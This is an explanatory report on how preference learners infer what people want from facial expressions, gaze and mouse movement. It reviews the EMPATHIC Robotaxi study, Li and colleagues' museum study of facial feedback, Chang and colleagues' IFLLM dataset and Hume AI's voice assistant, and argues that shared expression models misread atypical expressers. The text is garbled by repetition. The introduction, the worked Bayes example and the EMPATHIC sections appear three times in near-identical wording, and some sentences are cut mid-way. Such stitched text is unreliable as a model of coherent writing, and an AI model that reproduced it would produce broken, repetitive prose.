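# How preference learners misread people whose faces, voices and attention do not follow the assumed pattern

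## How systems infer what people want from their reactions

Some AI systems estimate what a person wants from the person's reactions, without waiting for an instruction. For example, a music assistant with a camera suggests a song, records the listener's face, and estimates from the recording whether the listener likes the song. It then plays more songs of the same kind if the listener smiles, or changes style if the listener frowns or their face hardly moves.

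The smile is a *reaction*, an observable response that a person does not give as an instruction. Sighs, glances and time spent reading are also reactions. The assistant is a *preference learner*, a system that uses evidence to estimate what a person values and acts on the estimate. Researchers usually write "reward learner", because they represent a person's values as a numerical reward for each outcome. Pressing "skip" or telling the assistant to stop playing jazz is an *explicit choice*, a deliberate selection, correction or statement that a person makes to show what they want.

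Developers have a practical reason to look beyond explicit choices because people make so few of them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of chatbot users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But everyone who reads an answer spends some time on it.

To infer from a smile that a person likes something, a preference learner needs an *expression model*, which is the assumed probability of each reaction given what the person values and the situation. Researchers also call this an observation model. Most systems apply the same model to every user, and this *shared expression model* is the source of nearly all the misreadings described in this report.

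### What one smile is worth

Suppose the assistant starts out undecided, with a 50% belief that the listener likes the song. Suppose also that its expression model has people smiling at 60% of the songs they like and at 20% of the songs they dislike. (The figures are invented, to show the arithmetic.) The listener smiles. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new belief:

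P(like | smile) = P(smile | like) × P(like) / [P(smile | like) × P(like) + P(smile | dislike) × P(dislike)]

= 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

A quicker way to do the same calculation is to divide 60% by 20%. The result, 3, is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a reaction is if the person likes something than if they dislike it. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio turns even odds into three to one. A missing smile is also evidence. Its ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or one half, so it lowers the estimated probability that the person likes something from 50% to 33%.

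Only one thing in this calculation came from the listener, namely the smile. The designer supplied the other three numbers.

A second listener concentrates on music with a still face and smiles at one song in twenty, whether the song is good or bad. The true likelihood ratio for this person is 1, so their face carries no information about the song. The assistant still marks down nearly every song it plays, including the ones the listener loves. A third listener smiles out of embarrassment at bad songs and rarely smiles at good ones, so the two percentages are swapped. One smile from this listener should lower the assistant's belief that the song is good to 25%, but the assistant raises it to 75%.

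Both are *atypical expressers*, people whose reactions follow probabilities clearly different from the shared expression model. The term describes a mismatch between a person and a model, not a defect in the person, and changing the model would change who counts as atypical. The mismatch leads to *value misattribution*, which means wrongly concluding that a person likes, dislikes or is indifferent to something.

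Inverse planning applies the same kind of reasoning to deliberate actions. It assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals, given what they believe, and computes which goals would make the observed actions probable. Just as interpreting a smile requires a model of expressions, inverse planning requires a model of how goals lead to actions, and either model can fit a particular person badly.

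### Learning the expression model from paid observers

A real system cannot use made-up percentages, so its designers need recordings of people reacting to things, along with accurate information about what those people wanted. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a neat way to get both. The work is old by the field's standards, but it is still a good example of how a shared expression model is built step by step.

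Cui and colleagues start with the usual mathematical description of an agent making decisions, which has states, actions and a reward for each outcome, but they place the reward function in the mind of a human observer, where the agent cannot see it. The agent instead gets observations of the person and an "observation function", which gives the probability of each observation given what the agent has done and what the person values. This function is an expression model. Their definition lets it depend on every environmental and human factor that changes how someone reacts, though the system they built had to be much simpler.

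The researchers gave observers a financial stake in the task so that they would know what the observers wanted. Each observer sat in an isolated room and watched *Robotaxi*, in which a simulated yellow bus moved around an eight-by-eight grid. Picking up a passenger was worth +6, hitting a roadblock −1 and crashing into a parked car −5. Observers started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a vehicle for each session, and then won or lost chips at those same rates. At the end, they exchanged their chips for a gift card. The researchers could therefore reasonably assume that every observer wanted the bus to pick up passengers and avoid crashes. They told observers only that they were recording reactions for research, so nobody was trying to teach the bus.

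The bus was deliberately made to drive badly. It repeatedly picked one of three plans at random, heading for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, which gave the observers plenty to react to.

Software called OpenFace extracted head position and the activity of individual facial muscles from each video frame, and a neural network used a short window of these features to produce a probability for each of the three rewards. The network received no information about the bus, so that it could in principle be reused for another task.

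In the last step, the system used those probabilities to estimate what the observer valued. Three kinds of object and three rewards make six possible rankings, and the system started by giving each the same probability. Suppose the bus reaches a passenger and the network, from the observer's face, assigns 0.6 to "+6", 0.25 to "−1" and 0.15 to "−5" (again, invented figures). The system multiplies the probability of each ranking by the figure for the value that ranking gives a passenger, then rescales the results to add up to one. The combined probability of the two rankings that put passengers at +6 rises from one third to 0.6. After a whole episode of such events, the system takes the most probable ranking as its estimate, and the bus can plan its route accordingly.

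Unlike in the music example, the network goes directly from reaction to reward, so nobody writes down how often people smile at good news. The expression model is implicit in the network's weights and reflects whatever was common among the people in the training data.

### Whom it worked for

Those 17 people each watched three episodes. Cui and colleagues held back one episode per person for the final test and scored the inferred rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 on average for random guessing and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. The network did significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024, or p = 0.0207 without an extra training signal from hand-labelled gestures). It had trained on each person's other episodes, so this part of the study does not measure how well it would do with a stranger.

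Six of the researchers had also tried the task themselves. They watched recordings of the observers beside a version of the game with the object types disguised, and guessed what each type was worth. Their average τ was 0.21, not reliably different from chance. The best of the six scored 0.57 and the worst −0.18, so the faces did contain the information, at least for a viewer who could use it.

Scores also varied a good deal between observers. On the episodes that the six researchers had judged, the network did well on the people they had found easy to judge and badly on those they had found hard, with a few exceptions. The people who were hard to judge may have shown little, in which case no model could do much with their faces, or they may have shown plenty in a style that misled both the researchers and the network. A τ near zero would fit the first explanation and a clearly negative τ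 the second, but with one short episode per person, a negative score could easily be luck.

Smiles made up a large portion of the gestures in the recordings, but they did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events. Frowns and nods were much more informative. Several earlier systems had counted a smile as positive feedback, and for this group that rule would have given a large weight to a reaction whose likelihood ratio was somewhere near 1. Cui and colleagues allow that the finding could be particular to their setting, though it agrees with earlier research on what smiles mean. They also noticed that reactions to a loss of 1 and a loss of 5 looked very similar, so a single gesture might distinguish good events from bad ones but give little information about how bad an event was.

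Ten observers who were not in the training data each watched one live episode, during which the system updated its reward estimates from their faces and changed how the bus drove. In nine sessions, the bus earned more than a randomly driving one would. In seven, the rewards that the system finally rated most probable were ones that lead to optimal driving, which is a slightly weaker result than identifying the exact ranking. Only three sessions ended with the system assigning a probability close to 1 to passengers ranking first.

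The three sessions without the right answer do not safely show that the observers were atypical expressers. According to the appendix, the pandemic prevented laboratory sessions, so the researchers recruited friends and ran the sessions informally at home. These observers were not paid, which removed the main reason to believe that they wanted the bus to earn points, and they had no practice drive to learn the game. Any of the three may have been bored or confused about the rules. Cui and colleagues suspect that both changes made the results worse.

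The framework was also tested on a robot arm sorting cans into a recycling bin, where the paper's best result needs careful interpretation.

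## How systems infer what people want from their reactions

Some AI systems estimate what a person wants from their reactions, without waiting for an instruction. For example, a music assistant with a camera suggests a song, records the listener's face, and uses the recording to guess whether the listener likes the song. It then plays more songs of the same kind if the listener smiles, or switches to a different style if the listener frowns or their face hardly moves.

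The smile is a *reaction*, an observable response that a person does not give as an instruction. Sighs, glances and time spent reading are reactions too. The assistant is a *preference learner*, a system that uses evidence to estimate what a person values and acts on the estimate. Researchers usually write "reward learner" because they represent a person's values as a numerical reward for each outcome. If the listener presses "skip" or tells the assistant to stop playing jazz, that is an *explicit choice*, a selection, correction or statement made deliberately to show what the person wants.

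People make few explicit choices, so developers have a practical reason to look beyond them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But everyone who reads an answer spends some time on it.

To infer from a smile that a person likes something, a preference learner needs an *expression model*, which specifies the assumed probability of each reaction given what the person values and the situation. Researchers also call this an observation model. A model applied to every user is a *shared expression model*, and it can lead the system to misread anyone who reacts differently from what the model assumes.

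### What one smile is worth

Suppose the assistant starts out undecided, with a 50% belief that the listener likes the song. Suppose also that its expression model has people smiling at 60% of the songs they like and at 20% of the songs they dislike. (The figures are invented, to show the arithmetic.) The listener smiles. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new belief:

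P(like | smile) = P(smile | like) × P(like) / [P(smile | like) × P(like) + P(smile | dislike) × P(dislike)]

= 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

The *likelihood ratio* gives the same result more quickly. It is the probability of a reaction if the person likes something, divided by its probability if they dislike it. For a smile, this is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. Multiplying the starting odds by 3 turns even odds into three to one. A missing smile is also evidence, with a ratio of 40% divided by 80%, or one half, so it lowers the belief from 50% to 33%.

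Only one thing in this calculation came from the listener, namely the smile. The designer supplied the other three numbers.

A second listener concentrates on music with a still face and smiles at one song in twenty, whether the song is good or bad. The true likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the listener's face carries no information about the song. The assistant still lowers its estimate of nearly every song it plays, including the ones the listener loves. A third listener smiles out of embarrassment at bad songs and rarely at good ones, with the two percentages swapped. One smile from this listener should lower the assistant's belief that the song is good to 25%, but the assistant raises it to 75%.

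Both are *atypical expressers*, people whose reactions follow probabilities clearly different from those in the shared expression model. The term describes a mismatch between a person and a model, not a defect in the person, and if the designer changed the model, different people would become atypical. Atypical expressers are subject to *value misattribution*, which means wrongly concluding that a person likes, dislikes or is indifferent to something.

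Inverse planning applies the same kind of reasoning to deliberate actions. It assumes that people choose actions they believe will serve their goals, and computes which goals would make the observed actions probable. This assumption plays the same role as the expression model used to interpret a smile, and it can fit a particular person just as badly.

### Learning the expression model from paid observers

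Designers of a real system need recordings of people reacting to things, along with a record of what those people actually wanted. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to get both. The paper is old for this field, but it explains every step.

Cui and colleagues begin with the usual mathematical description of an agent making decisions, with states, actions and a reward for each outcome, but they place the reward function inside a human observer, where the agent cannot see it. The agent instead receives observations of the person and an "observation function", which gives the probability of each observation given what the agent has done and what the person privately values. This function is an expression model. In principle, it can depend on every environmental and human factor that changes how someone reacts,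 but the system they built had to be much simpler.

The researchers paid observers according to how well a simulated bus performed, so that they would know what the observers wanted. Each observer sat in an isolated room and watched *Robotaxi*, in which a yellow bus moves around an eight-by-eight grid. The bus scored +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for crashing into a parked car. Observers started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a vehicle for each session. They then won or lost chips according to the bus's score, and exchanged their chips for a gift card at the end. Because observers had money at stake, the researchers could reasonably assume that they all wanted the bus to pick up passengers and avoid crashes. The researchers told observers only that their reactions were being recorded for research, and did not ask them to teach the bus.

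The bus was designed to drive badly. It repeatedly chose at random among three plans, which were to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and this gave the observers plenty to react to.

Software called OpenFace then extracted head position and facial muscle activity from each video frame. A neural network took a short window of these features and produced a probability for each of the three rewards. The network was given no information about the bus so that it could in principle be used for another task.

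In the last step, the system uses those probabilities to infer what the observer values. Three kinds of object and three rewards make six possible rankings, and the system starts by treating them as equally likely. Suppose the bus reaches a passenger and the network, from the observer's face, assigns 0.6 to "+6", 0.25 to "−1" and 0.15 to "−5" (again, invented figures). The system multiplies the probability of each ranking by the figure for the value that ranking gives a passenger, then rescales the results to add up to one. The two rankings that put passengers at +6 rise from a combined probability of one third to 0.6. After a whole episode of such events, the system takes the most probable ranking as its estimate, and the bus can plan its route accordingly.

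Here, unlike in the music example, the network goes directly from reaction to reward, so nobody writes down how often people smile at good news. The expression model is in the network's weights and reflects whatever was common among the people in the training data.

### Whom it worked for

Each of the 17 people watched three episodes. Cui and colleagues held back one episode per person for the final test and scored the inferred rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 on average for random guessing and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. The network did significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024, or p = 0.0207 without an extra training signal from hand-labelled gestures). All 17 test episodes came from people whose other episodes were available for training, so this part of the study cannot show how well the network would do with a stranger.

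Six of the researchers had also tried the task themselves. They watched recordings of the observers beside a version of the game with the object types disguised, and guessed what each type was worth. Their average τ was 0.21, not reliably different from chance, with individual scores ranging from −0.18 to 0.57. So the faces did contain information about the objects' values, at least for a viewer who could use it.

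Scores also varied between observers. On the same episodes that the six researchers had judged, the network did well on the people they had found easy to read and badly on those they had found hard, with a few exceptions. Some observers may have shown too little on their faces for any model to use, or they may have reacted visibly but in a style that misled both the human judges and the network. A τ near zero would fit a blank face and a clearly negative τ would fit a misleading style, but with one short episode per person, a negative score could easily be luck.

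Smiles made up a large portion of the gestures in the recordings but did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events. Frowns and nods correlated more strongly. Several earlier systems had counted a smile as positive feedback, and for this group that rule would have given a large weight to a reaction whose likelihood ratio was near 1. Cui and colleagues allow that the finding could be particular to their setting, though it agrees with earlier research on what smiles mean. They also noticed that the reactions around a loss of 1 and a loss of 5 looked very similar, so a single gesture might distinguish good events from bad ones without showing how bad an event was.

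Ten new observers, none of them in the training data, each watched one live episode in which the bus updated its estimate of the rewards from their faces and changed its driving accordingly. In nine sessions the bus scored higher than a randomly driving one would. In seven, the system ended by giving the highest probability to rewards that lead to optimal driving, which is a slightly weaker result than identifying the exact ranking. In only three did it end with a probability close to 1 that passengers ranked first.

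The three sessions that ended with the wrong rewards on top do not reliably indicate atypical expression, because any of the three observers may have been bored or unsure of the rules. Cui and colleagues explain in an appendix that social distancing during the pandemic led them to recruit friends and run the sessions informally at home. They did not pay these observers, which removed the main reason to believe that the observers wanted the bus to earn points, and they gave them no practice drive to learn the game. Cui and colleagues suspect that both changes made the results worse.

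They also tested the network on a second task, in which 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm sort cans into a recycling bin. The network's ranking of the robot's movements agreed with the true ranking at τ = 0.70 (p = 0.034), which looks like the strongest result in the paper. That ranking used scores averaged over everyone who watched each movement, which cancels out individual quirks. A household robot with one owner couldn't average across people in this way.

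The observers were mostly computer science students, aged 18 to 28. Cui and colleagues warn that the learned mapping may lead to unexpected behaviour with people who are under-represented in the training data, and that any one model may work better for some populations than for others. They expected a single mapping to be useful in general. They also expected training on specific users to work better, but did not test this.

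### When people make faces on purpose

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) studied a far larger and more mixed group in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, they had 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, spend up to 15 minutes training a computer player of a Super Mario game, and they kept the data of 498. They used TAMER, a training framework that two of the EMPATHIC researchers, Knox and Stone, had proposed years earlier. A TAMER trainer presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict the trainer's approval and chooses the actions it predicts will get the most. The key presses are explicit choices, and they were the only feedback that trained the agent in the museum. The researchers also recorded the visitors' faces on camera to find out whether facial expressions could have trained it instead.

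Afterwards, Li and colleagues cut out two seconds of video around each of about 207,000 key presses and trained a network to tell approval from disapproval by the face alone. They tested it only on people who were not in the training data, which makes this a fairer test of whether one model of expressions works for different people than the 17 held-out episodes of *Robotaxi*. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

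The network was right 66% of the time for visitors who only trained the agent, and 73% for visitors who could see their rank on a leaderboard against the family or friends they came with. Li and colleagues told some visitors that their facial expressions would also help train the agent. For these visitors, the network was right 70% of the time without the leaderboard and 78% with it.

When people are told this, someone who smiles at the screen because they think the agent is learning from it is giving the agent an instruction, so the smile is no longer a reaction in the sense used here. Li and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to people exaggerating their expressions, and measurements of facial movement support this explanation. The figures for spontaneous reactions are 66% and 73%, and even there the task was easier because the researchers knew from the key press exactly when the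 person was making a judgment. A music assistant gets no such cue, and its listener may be smiling at something unrelated to the music, such as a text message.

Li and colleagues simulated replacing the key presses throughout each recorded session with the network's guesses. In the three conditions with lower accuracy, the agent learned only a little better than it did from random feedback. With guesses from the condition with 78% accuracy, it scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 when approval and disapproval were identified perfectly. These accuracies are also averages over everyone in a condition, so a network that averages 66% could be fairly accurate for most people but mistake approval for disapproval, and the reverse, in others.

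### Reading time as a sign of liking

Few people want a chatbot to film their faces, and tracking the mouse is less conspicuous. In a 2026 study, Chang and colleagues built a dataset called IFLLM from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers asked language models questions on topics they chose. About ten times a second, a website recorded the position of the mouse and where on the screen they were looking, as estimated from an ordinary webcam. In 695 of the tasks, a worker compared two answers side by side and stated which was better. The goal was to predict this stated preference, or explicit choice.

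Reward models given only the question and the two answers correctly predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, close to chance, probably because all the answers came from good models and had few obvious errors. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 64% with features of gaze and mouse movement added. Removing the mouse data lowered accuracy more than removing the gaze data.

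The 64% is probably slightly too high. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the parts they later used for testing, which tends to inflate results. With every feature included, the same method scored 61%. The improvement over text is modest but probably real.

The forest learned that people tend to spend longer on the answer they like and read further into it. That seems fine as an expression model for the average worker, but the workers did not all read alike. Chang and colleagues grouped their gaze paths by similarity and found that some workers went straight through an answer, quickly or slowly, and then stopped to judge it. Others read up to a point and went back over what they had already seen, and some barely read the answer at all. Time spent rereading a muddled paragraph counts the same as time spent enjoying a good one.

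Chang and colleagues tried to account for such variety by adding features for user identity, but the forest either didn't use them or did worse with them, so they left them out. Individual style may still matter. The features covered only the five most active workers, so they carried almost no information about everyone else. To benefit from them, the forest would also have had to learn rules such as "for this worker, a long look means dislike", and 695 comparisons spread over 59 people come to about a dozen each, which is very little data for learning a person's habits.

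Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models to prefer the answers that the forest had marked as preferred. An AI judge scored them on a ten-point scale. Training improved scores by 0.35 points when the forest's guesses were based on mouse movement and text length, and by 0.12 when they were based on text alone. A wrong guess about one worker now affects other people too, because it becomes a small part of the training of a model they will use.

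### A voice assistant that optimises for satisfaction

Among commercial developers, Hume AI, a New York company that measures emotional expression, has been unusually open about wanting to learn from reactions. In March 2024 it launched its Empathic Voice Interface, or EVI, a voice assistant that adjusts its words and tone to the user's emotional expressions. The company's founder, Alan Cowen, presented EVI as an alternative to AI guided by ratings and instructions, one that would learn "directly from proxies of human happiness" and update its knowledge "with every new person it talks to". On an early product page, Hume AI said EVI learned from users' reactions to improve itself, "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". On a later page, from the time of EVI's second version, the company described the assistant as optimised for satisfaction through "reinforcement learning for human expression".

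It is hard to say how literally to take this. Contrary Research's *Hume AI*, a profile written for investors, describes the technique as tuning a model's output towards the qualities people prefer in a voice. That would mean learning which voices people like in general, whereas Cowen's words suggest something closer to inferring what a particular caller wants from a particular sigh. Hume published no experiment comparable to the studies above that would settle the question.

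In January 2026 Hume AI (2026) announced a new chief executive, Cowen's move to Google, a non-exclusive licence of some of its technology to Google, and a growing business in voice data and evaluation for other AI laboratories. In April 2026 it was still selling its *Empathic Voice Interface* (EVI) as an assistant that responds to emotions in real time, but the product page no longer included the claims about learning from reactions and optimising for satisfaction. In June the company closed the older version of its service for measuring expressions. As of late November it was marketing a new one, which it recommends for uses that include guiding a voice agent's next response, tone or pace. Hume AI now offers to read the user's expression and respond to it in the moment, and anyone who wants a system that learns from those readings has to build it.

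Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, written for the service that closed in June, explained that a score reflects how likely an "average human perceiver" would be to use a given emotion word for the expression, and that the scores are "not a direct readout" of what someone is experiencing. This creates a problem for atypical expressers. If the average perceiver takes a person's flat voice for boredom, an accurate score will be high for boredom whether or not the person is bored. The FAQ also suggested that developers of an AI tutor, for example, could fine-tune it directly using expression measures that predict students' performance and well-being.

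Not every voice assistant responds to its user's tone. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four leading systems, one from OpenAI, one from Google and two from Alibaba, on tasks in which words and delivery both carried meaning. All four acted on the words. They ended calls with crying callers who insisted that nothing was wrong. Ignoring delivery gives users with still faces or flat voices some protection from being misread, but it also leaves distress like the callers' without a response. A developer who sets out to fix this will need an expression model.

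### What gets fitted to the individual

Each study made some adjustment for differences between the people on camera.

| Source | Shared by everyone | Adjusted for the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | One network from facial features to rewards | Average head position, subtracted from each new reading |
| Li and colleagues | One type of network from face to approval, tested on strangers | Face shape, warped onto an average frontal face |
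| Chang and colleagues | One random forest from gaze and mouse to preference | Webcam eye tracking, recalibrated at each session |
| Hume AI | Scores based on many people's ratings of expressions | Optional custom models, which customers fit to an application |

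## How systems infer what people want from their reactions

Some AI systems estimate what a person wants from the way the person reacts, without waiting for an instruction. For example, a music assistant with a camera suggests a song, records the listener's face, and uses software to guess from the recording whether the listener likes the song. It then plays more songs of the same kind if the listener smiles, and changes style if the listener frowns or their face hardly moves.

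The smile is a *reaction*, an observable response that a person does not give as an instruction. Sighs, glances and time spent reading are reactions too. The assistant is a *preference learner*, a system that uses evidence to estimate what a person values and acts on the estimate. Researchers usually call this a "reward learner" because they represent a person's values as a numerical reward for each outcome. If the listener presses "skip" or tells the assistant to stop playing jazz, that is an *explicit choice*, a selection, correction or statement meant to show what the person wants.

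People make few explicit choices, which gives developers a practical reason to look beyond them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But everyone who reads an answer spends some time on it.

To infer from a smile that a person likes something, a preference learner needs an *expression model*, which is the assumed probability of each reaction given what the person values and the situation. Researchers also call this an observation model. If the designer applies the same model to every user, it is a *shared expression model*, and the learner can misread people whose reactions don't fit it.

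### What one smile is worth

Suppose the assistant starts out undecided, with a 50% belief that the listener likes the song. Suppose also that its expression model has people smiling at 60% of the songs they like and at 20% of the songs they dislike. (These are invented figures, to show the arithmetic.) The listener smiles. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new belief:

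P(like | smile) = P(smile | like) × P(like) / [P(smile | like) × P(like) + P(smile | dislike) × P(dislike)]

= 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

A quicker way to do the same calculation is to use odds. Dividing 60% by 20% gives 3, the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable a reaction is if the person likes something than if they dislike it. Multiplying even starting odds by this ratio gives odds of three to one. A missing smile is also evidence. Its ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or one half, so it lowers the belief from 50% to 33%.

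Only one thing in this calculation came from the listener, namely the smile. The designer supplied the other three numbers.

A second listener concentrates on music with a still face and smiles at one song in twenty, whether the song is good or bad. This person's true likelihood ratio is 1, so the face carries no information about the song. The assistant still marks down nearly every song, including the ones the listener loves. A third listener smiles at bad songs out of embarrassment and rarely smiles at good ones, with the two percentages swapped. One smile from this listener should lower the assistant's belief to 25%, but the assistant raises it to 75%.

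Both are *atypical expressers*, people whose reactions follow probabilities clearly different from those in the shared expression model. The term describes a mismatch between a person and a model, not a defect in the person, and changing the model would make a different set of people atypical. Atypical expressers are subject to *value misattribution*, in which a system wrongly concludes that a person likes, dislikes or is indifferent to something.

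Inverse planning applies the same kind of reasoning to deliberate actions. It assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals, given what they believe, and computes which goals would make the observed actions probable. The assumed link from goals to actions plays the same role as the expression model used to interpret a smile, and it can fit a particular person just as badly.

### Learning the expression model from paid observers

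To build a system that infers what people want from their reactions, designers need recordings of people reacting and the truth about what those people wanted. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a neat way to get both. The paper is old by the field's standards, but it lays out every step.

Cui and colleagues start from the usual mathematical description of an agent making decisions, with states, actions and a reward for each outcome, but they place the reward function in the mind of a human observer, where the agent cannot see it. The agent instead receives observations of the person and an "observation function", which gives the probability of each observation given what the agent has done and what the person privately values. This function is an expression model. In the formal definition, it can depend on every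 environmental and human factor that changes how someone reacts, though the system they built had to be much simpler.

The researchers tied observers' pay to a game's score, which let them reasonably assume that every observer wanted the player to do well. Each observer sat in an isolated room and watched *Robotaxi*, in which a simulated yellow bus drove around an eight-by-eight grid. Picking up a passenger was worth +6, hitting a roadblock −1 and crashing into a parked car −5. Observers started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a vehicle for each session, and then won or lost chips according to the bus's score. At the end, they exchanged their chips for a gift card. The researchers told observers only that they were recording reactions for research, and did not ask them to teach the bus.

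The bus was designed to drive badly. It repeatedly chose at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, which gave the observers plenty to react to.

OpenFace software then extracted head position and facial muscle activity from each video frame. A neural network took a short window of these features and produced a probability for each of the three rewards. The network received no information about the bus, so that it could in principle be used for another task.

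In the last step, the system used those probabilities to infer what the observer valued. Three rewards can be assigned to three kinds of object in six ways, and the system started with equal belief in each of these rankings. Suppose the bus reaches a passenger and, from the observer's face, the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to +6, 0.25 to −1 and 0.15 to −5 (these figures are also invented). The system multiplies its belief in each ranking by the probability of the value that ranking gives a passenger, then rescales the results to add up to one. Two of the six rankings value passengers at +6, so the combined belief in them rises from one third to 0.6. After a whole episode of such events, the system took the most probable ranking as its estimate, which the bus could use to plan its route.

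Unlike in the music example, the network goes directly from reaction to reward, so nobody writes down how often people smile at good news. The expression model is in the network's weights and reflects whatever was common among the people in the training data.

### Whom it worked for

Those 17 people each watched three episodes. Cui and colleagues held back one episode per person for the final test and scored the inferred rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 on average for random guessing. The network did significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024, or p = 0.0207 without an extra training signal from hand-labelled gestures). Each person's other episodes were available for training, so this part of the study cannot show how the network would do with a stranger.

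Six of the researchers also tried the task themselves. They watched recordings of the observers beside a version of the game with the object types disguised, and guessed what each object was worth. Their average τ was 0.21, not reliably different from chance. The worst of the six scored −0.18, but the best reached 0.57, so the faces did contain the information, at least for a viewer skilled at using it.

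Scores also varied between observers. When the network ran on the same episodes that the six researchers had judged, it mostly did well on the people they had found easy to read and badly on those they had found hard. Some observers may have shown too little on their faces for any model to use, or they may have shown plenty in a style that misled both the researchers and the network. A τ near zero would fit a blank face and a clearly negative τ would fit a misleading style, but with one short episode per person, a negative score could easily be due to chance.

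Smiles made up a large portion of the recorded gestures but did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events. Frowns and nods correlated more strongly. Several earlier systems had counted a smile as positive feedback, and for this group that rule would have given a large weight to a reaction whose likelihood ratio was somewhere near 1. Cui and colleagues say the finding could be specific to their setting, though it agrees with earlier research on what smiles mean. They also noticed that the reactions around a loss of 1 and a loss of 5 looked very similar, so a single gesture might distinguish a good event from a bad one without showing how bad it was.

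Ten observers who were not in the training data then each watched one live episode, during which the system used their facial reactions to update its estimate of the rewards and adjust how the bus drove. In nine sessions, the bus earned more than it would have by driving randomly. In seven, the system ended by giving the highest probability to rewards that lead to optimal driving, a slightly easier target than the exact ranking. In only three was it close to certain that passengers ranked highest.

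The three sessions that ended with the wrong rewards ranked highest do not show that those observers were atypical expressers, because any of them may have been bored or unsure of the rules. Cui and colleagues explain in an appendix that social distancing during the pandemic led them to recruit friends and run the sessions informally at home. The observers were unpaid, which removed the main reason to believe that they wanted the bus to earn points, and they had no practice drive to learn the game. Cui and colleagues suspect that both changes made the results worse.

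The researchers also tested the network on a second task, in which a robot arm sorted cans into a recycling bin, with 14 of the original observers. When the network's scores were averaged over everyone who watched each movement, the resulting ranking of movements agreed with the true ranking at τ = 0.70 (p = 0.034), which looks like the strongest result in the paper. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, but a household robot with one owner would have only that person's reactions to learn from.

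The observers were mostly computer science students, aged 18 to 28. Cui and colleagues warn that the learned mapping may lead to unexpected behaviour with people under-represented in the training data, and that a model may work better for some populations than for others. They expected a single mapping to be useful in general and training on specific users to work better still, but they did not test whether user-specific training was better.

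### When people make faces on purpose

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) studied a far larger and more mixed group: 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes training a computer player of a Super Mario game, and the researchers kept the data of 498. They used TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone, two of the EMPATHIC researchers, had proposed earlier. A TAMER trainer presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict the trainer's approval and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. These key presses are explicit choices, and only they trained the agent in the museum. The researchers used cameras to study whether facial expressions could have replaced the key presses.

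Afterwards, Li and colleagues took two seconds of video around each of about 207,000 key presses and trained a network to tell approval from disapproval from the face alone. They tested it only on people who were not in its training data, so this tests a shared expression model more fairly than the 17 held-out episodes of *Robotaxi* did. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

The network was right 66% of the time for visitors who simply trained the agent, and 73% for visitors who could also see a leaderboard ranking them against the family or friends they came with. Li and colleagues told other visitors that their facial expressions would also help train the agent. For these visitors, the network was right 70% of the time without the leaderboard and 78% with it.

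When people smile at the screen because they think the agent is learning from their faces, the smile is an instruction rather than a reaction. Li and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to people exaggerating their expressions, and their measurements of facial movement support this, which suggests that the people adapted to the model. For spontaneous reactions, accuracy was 66% and 73%, and even those results were helped by a key press that marked exactly when the person was making a judgment. A music assistant has no such cue, and a listener's smile may be a response to something other than the music, such as a text message.

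Li and colleagues ran a simulation in which the network's guesses replaced the key presses throughout each recorded session. In the three conditions with lower accuracy, the agent learned only a little better than it did from random feedback. With guesses from the 78% group, it scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 when every approval and disapproval was identified correctly. The accuracies are also averages over everyone in a condition, so an average of 66% could come from a network that is fairly accurate for most people but mistakes approval for disapproval, and vice versa, in others.

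### Reading time as a sign of liking

Systems can also try to infer what people prefer from how they move their eyes and mouse while reading. Chang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called IFLLM from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers asked language models questions on topics they had picked from a list. About ten times a second, a website recorded the position of the mouse and used an ordinary webcam to estimate where on the screen the worker was looking. In 695 of the tasks, a worker compared two answers side by side and stated which was better. The goal was to predict this explicit choice.

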